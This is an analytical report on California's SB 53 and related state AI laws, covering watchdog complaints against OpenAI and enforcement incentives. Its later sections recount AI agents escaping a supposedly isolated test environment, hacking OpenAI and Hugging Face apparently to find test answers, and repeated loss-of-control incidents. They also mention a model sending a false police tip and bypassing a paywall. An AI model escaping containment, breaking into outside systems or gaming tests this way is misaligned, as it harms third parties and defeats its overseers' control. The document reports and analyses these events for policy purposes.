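Illinois's SB 315 adopts a framework similar to California's, and lawmakers in other states, including Michigan, have introduced related bills. California added two audit laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, in September 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), these laws made California the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a system of state-recognised independent organisations for checking AI. State agencies or the attorney general will enforce the two laws.

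Audits could provide the neutral assessment that peer criticism lacks. If a recognised auditor had examined a developer's testing, a rival who doubted the testing could ask the developer to publish the auditor's findings, and a refusal would be informative. The usefulness of audits will depend largely on who pays the auditors and how much they may publish.

Congress could override, or pre-empt, all these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft pre-emption legislation. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead make developers submit advanced models to federal testing. Sponsors will have to reintroduce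 any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

The Trump administration has favoured self-regulation. WilmerHale notes that leading AI executives met Trump to endorse that approach on 30 September, Newsom's deadline for signing California's new bills. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing them, published frameworks would again be voluntary, and critics would have no state official to complain to.

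### What critics gain from these laws

The laws set a deadline that critics can cite. A developer covered by SB 53 has to publish its report by the time it releases the model, so it can no longer release a model and say the report is "forthcoming", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2026, SpaceXAI published the card for Grok 4.5 six days after releasing the model. Unless another page on its website already held the required information, a critic could have called the delay a breach of the law rather than just poor practice.

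Developers also have less freedom to decide which models count as frontier models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Under SB 53, a model's status depends on the amount of computing used to train it, including later modifications. Outsiders can usually only estimate this amount, but the attorney general can demand the figure.

A published framework makes a vague norm easier to check. Like the Toxics Release Inventory, SB 53 requires disclosure without limiting the activity itself, but it also makes each developer follow its own published rules. Instead of saying that OpenAI tests too little, which is an opinion, a critic can claim that OpenAI said it would assign each model a risk tier and has not done so, which anyone can check online.

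SB 53's ban on false statements limits what a developer can safely say in reply to criticism. If its chief executive answers a rival's charge by saying the company ran every test in its framework when it did not, the denial may break the law. SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but the ban should still make specific denials more believable, since a false one now carries a penalty.

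Finally, a public charge can become an official complaint. California's Office of Emergency Services must give the public and developers a way to report critical safety incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who manage serious risks from retaliation if they report dangers or violations to the attorney general. A researcher who reads a rival's criticism and recognises the same shortcut at their own company can therefore report it to the state.

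### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul promises, made an early attempt to use SB 53 this way in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning that OpenAI thought it could help cause serious harm through hacking.

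*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's charge that OpenAI broke its own rules, which SB 53 had made binding. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

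OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had tested for this autonomy indirectly and concluded, with its internal safety advisers, that the model lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model.

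Nathan Calvin of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, read the same documents and thought they were clear. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI had little reason to be sure that the new one lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

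The Midas Project's best argument was that OpenAI could have clarified the rule before it had a model that might fall under it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Interpreting the rule at release looks self-serving, even if the interpretation is right. But the ambiguity makes a violation harder to prove, and a court might well accept a company's reasonable reading of a document it wrote.

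The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding, settlement or fine over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. Officials often have good reasons for such silence, but it leaves critics with no result to cite. OpenAI kept selling the model, and the public still does not know whether the company's reading of the framework was correct.

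### A second allegation that was easier to check

In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". The framework lists risk tiers for four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every area and taking precautions to match that tier.

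In September the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had judged the models under its older Preparedness Framework and put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. But the Midas Project said that framework had no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had recently been warning about.

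OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. That description doesn't explain why tiers are missing from the system cards. This charge is stronger than the one in February, which depended on the meaning of "autonomy", because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, so whether it broke the law depends on exactly what it had promised to publish.

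Even if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation and imposed the maximum fine, OpenAI would owe only $3 million. That would not by itself persuade a leading developer to delay a launch. An official finding that the company had broken its safety promises could hurt it much more with customers and staff, so the law probably does more by making criticism credible than by imposing fines.

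### How the laws can weaken criticism

A law that requires developers to keep their published promises gives them a reason to promise less. When xAI breached its own limit on lying in August 2025, the worst consequence was bad press. Under SB 53, a similar breach could lead to a fine. xAI no longer treats its models' lying rate as a pass-or-fail test. It may have had other reasons for the change, but critics can no longer accuse it of exceeding the limit.

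Companies can also reduce the legal risk by putting their bolder promises in a separate, voluntary document, where breaking one may bring criticism but is less likely to bring a fine. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI has had two documents since May. This approach has some merit, since companies might otherwise drop the bolder promises. But critics have to work out which document binds the company, and the company can answer a charge about one by pointing to the other, as OpenAI did in September.

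The law also gives companies a minimum to aim for. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly requires any particular test. A developer can summarise a modest set of assessments and tell critics it has done everything the law requires. That defence was not available when the standard was its competitors' best practice. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but does not require it.

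Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. These rules are sensible, but a critic can't tell whether a redaction protects a password system or hides an embarrassing result.

Some of the most useful information never reaches the public. Every three months, large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which is what outsiders see least. They also send incident reports to the state, which will publish only an anonymised annual account. Officials will therefore know more about the most serious problems, but rivals, journalists and customers may know little more than they did in 2025.

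Legal risk also changes what companies say. In February and September, OpenAI used almost the same phrase to express confidence in its compliance. A lawyer would approve of that wording because it makes no admission and is hard to disprove. By contrast, when Marks and Dan Hendrycks argued about xAI's testing in 2025, they made claims that later evidence could contradict.

Rivals may also decide that enforcement is now the attorney general's job, and leaving it to the state lets them avoid retaliation and questions about their own documents. Nolan's account of the February dispute quotes OpenAI, a watchdog and an advocate at Encode, but nobody at a competing developer. One dispute can't establish that SB 53 made rivals quieter. They may have kept quiet because they noticed ambiguous sentences in their own frameworks too.

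An experiment in Haifa, Israel, shows how a weak penalty can undermine a norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at the six centres that introduced a small fine, and stayed high after those centres dropped it. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine let them think of lateness as something they could buy. AI developers might similarly come to regard $1 million as the price of a late report. The comparison is limited because the parents paid privately, while a developer fined by California would be in the news.

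### The argument against a wall of shame

Another problem with public lists of broken promises is that a company that promises nothing can't appear on them. If critics run a "wall of shame" for developers that miss their own targets, a cautious company may decide not to set any.

Suppose a developer would gain 3 units of reputation by promising to have outsiders test every model, but thinks there is a 40% chance that it will someday break the promise. If it would lose 10 units by appearing on the wall, its expected loss is 4, which is more than the gain, so it does better not to make the promise. This is most likely to deter companies that take their promises seriously enough to worry about breaking them. A company that never meant to keep its word may also expect to talk its way out of trouble.

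The argument holds if developers lose nothing by refusing to make promises, and the campaign against Anthropic gives it some support, since the signers singled out the company that presented itself as the safest. But if critics also made a company that refused to promise lose 2, the developer in the example would be better off promising, because its net loss would be only 1. A list should therefore include the developers that made no commitment, and give credit to those that admit a lapse and correct it.

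A law can make organizations disclose problems they could otherwise keep quiet. In the United States, hospitals and insurers must report every data breach affecting 500 or more people, and the federal health department publishes the reports on its website, in a list that people in the health industry call the wall of shame. A hospital can't stay off the list by promising patients less privacy, because the law requires the report whatever the hospital has promised.

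SB 53 requires every large AI developer to publish a framework, so none can escape comparison by having no policy. But each developer writes its own rules. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A critic can catch a company breaking a strict rule more easily than a loose one, so critics who look only for violations will be hardest on the developers with the strictest rules. Critics therefore need to criticise weak frameworks as well as violations.

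### Whether companies act before a law takes effect

A company that expects a law can comply early, perhaps to win goodwill or to persuade legislators not to go further. It can also wait until it has to act, or hope the law never passes. The publication dates of AI developers' frameworks give some indication of which they chose.

| Document | Published | Nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's finished framework | 20 August 2025 | EU duties began on 2 August 2025 |
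| Anthropic's framework for California | 19 December 2025 | SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| xAI's revised framework | Dated 30 December 2025 | SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | The European Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026 |

Most of these documents appeared within three weeks of a date set by law. The laws clearly influenced the timing, but there is little evidence that companies complied long in advance. OpenAI published its framework four months after SB 53 took effect, although it already had its Preparedness Framework. The new framework uses European terms such as "systemic risk", so OpenAI was probably preparing for the European Commission as well as for California.

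Anthropic and xAI published documents for California despite the prospect of federal pre-emption. Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, and both companies published before the end of the month. A framework takes little work to produce, so they would have gained little by waiting for the courts. A developer might behave differently if a state required it to rebuild its security and Congress seemed likely to cancel the requirement within a year.

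Research on pollution suggests that the threat of a law can change how companies behave long before any date is set. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in 2000 that American companies had cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They argued that companies there had more reason to fear new rules and hoped to prevent them. Residents of those states may also have pressured companies directly, so fear of legislation is probably only part of the explanation.

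An expected law can also make conduct worse. American landowners may lose the right to cut timber if an endangered woodpecker settles in their trees. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that North Carolina owners with land near the birds' colonies tended to cut their pines earlier, before the birds could arrive. An AI developer could similarly rush to release a model before new duties begin. The EU gave developers a motive to do this by allowing two more years to comply for models already on the market by 2 August 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model that year, on 7 August, too late for the extension.

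The best time for critics to speak is probably in the weeks before a legal disclosure deadline. The company they are criticizing is already drafting its documents, its lawyers are paying attention, and adding a missing test or a clearer threshold is easier than it would be after publication.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of SB 53 in its first year began with an incident at OpenAI, not with a critic. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Agents running on these models, able to carry out long tasks with little human direction, reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, which concluded that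 they were looking for the answers to the test.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the incident over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. OpenAI told the state that it did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face informed it days later. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later cited the incident as a reason for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry.

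California said this event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), though it was the kind of event an AI safety law might seem designed for. The law's definition of a critical safety incident makes the state's view understandable. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. (Gluck's summary adds loss of property, but the law as signed in 2025 doesn't include it.) Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk has to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than the theft of a few datasets caused.

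Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to escape control can be a reportable incident even if no one is injured, but only if its conduct shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke deception. Officials evidently did not read the law as covering the attack by 700 agents on an outside company, though someone could argue that it showed such a risk. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, but that would not have helped because the act uses the same definition.

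Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so it might have covered the Hugging Face incident. Ziosi also argues that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A rule that requires reports only after people have been hurt is a poor way to learn from near misses.

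On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states nevertheless wrote to OpenAI, complaining that it had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was really isolated. OpenAI soon began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing, a far larger burden than producing a system card. OpenAI had suffered a break-in to its systems as well as embarrassment, so its own interest in better monitoring may explain much of the change.

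California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and on 30 September served OpenAI with a subpoena for more information. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the investigation as one of several into AI companies, including a reported one by the Federal Trade Commission. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

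Bonta sued on 16 November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and do not depend on its definition of an incident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The unfair competition law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties for two defendants would total only $400,000, although a court could count violations differently. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

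The lawsuit also suggests how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua notes that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Competitors could not have learned about the other 50 or so from OpenAI's public disclosures. OpenAI also gave Bonta less than he wanted in response to a subpoena, which the complaint says yielded publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

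OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer had found.

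That last point may help explain why competitors were poorly placed to lead the criticism. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November, also under the unfair competition law, which private parties can use if they have lost money or property. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. An Anthropic executive who criticized OpenAI over Hugging Face would have had to answer for those incidents.

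In both lawsuits, the plaintiffs use the companies' own candid statements against them. The nonprofits quote years of warnings by Altman, Amodei and Musk, and a passage in Anthropic's share prospectus about a catastrophe too large for insurers to cover. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Some developers' lawyers will respond by advising them to publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, so future plaintiffs may also use a company's silence against it.
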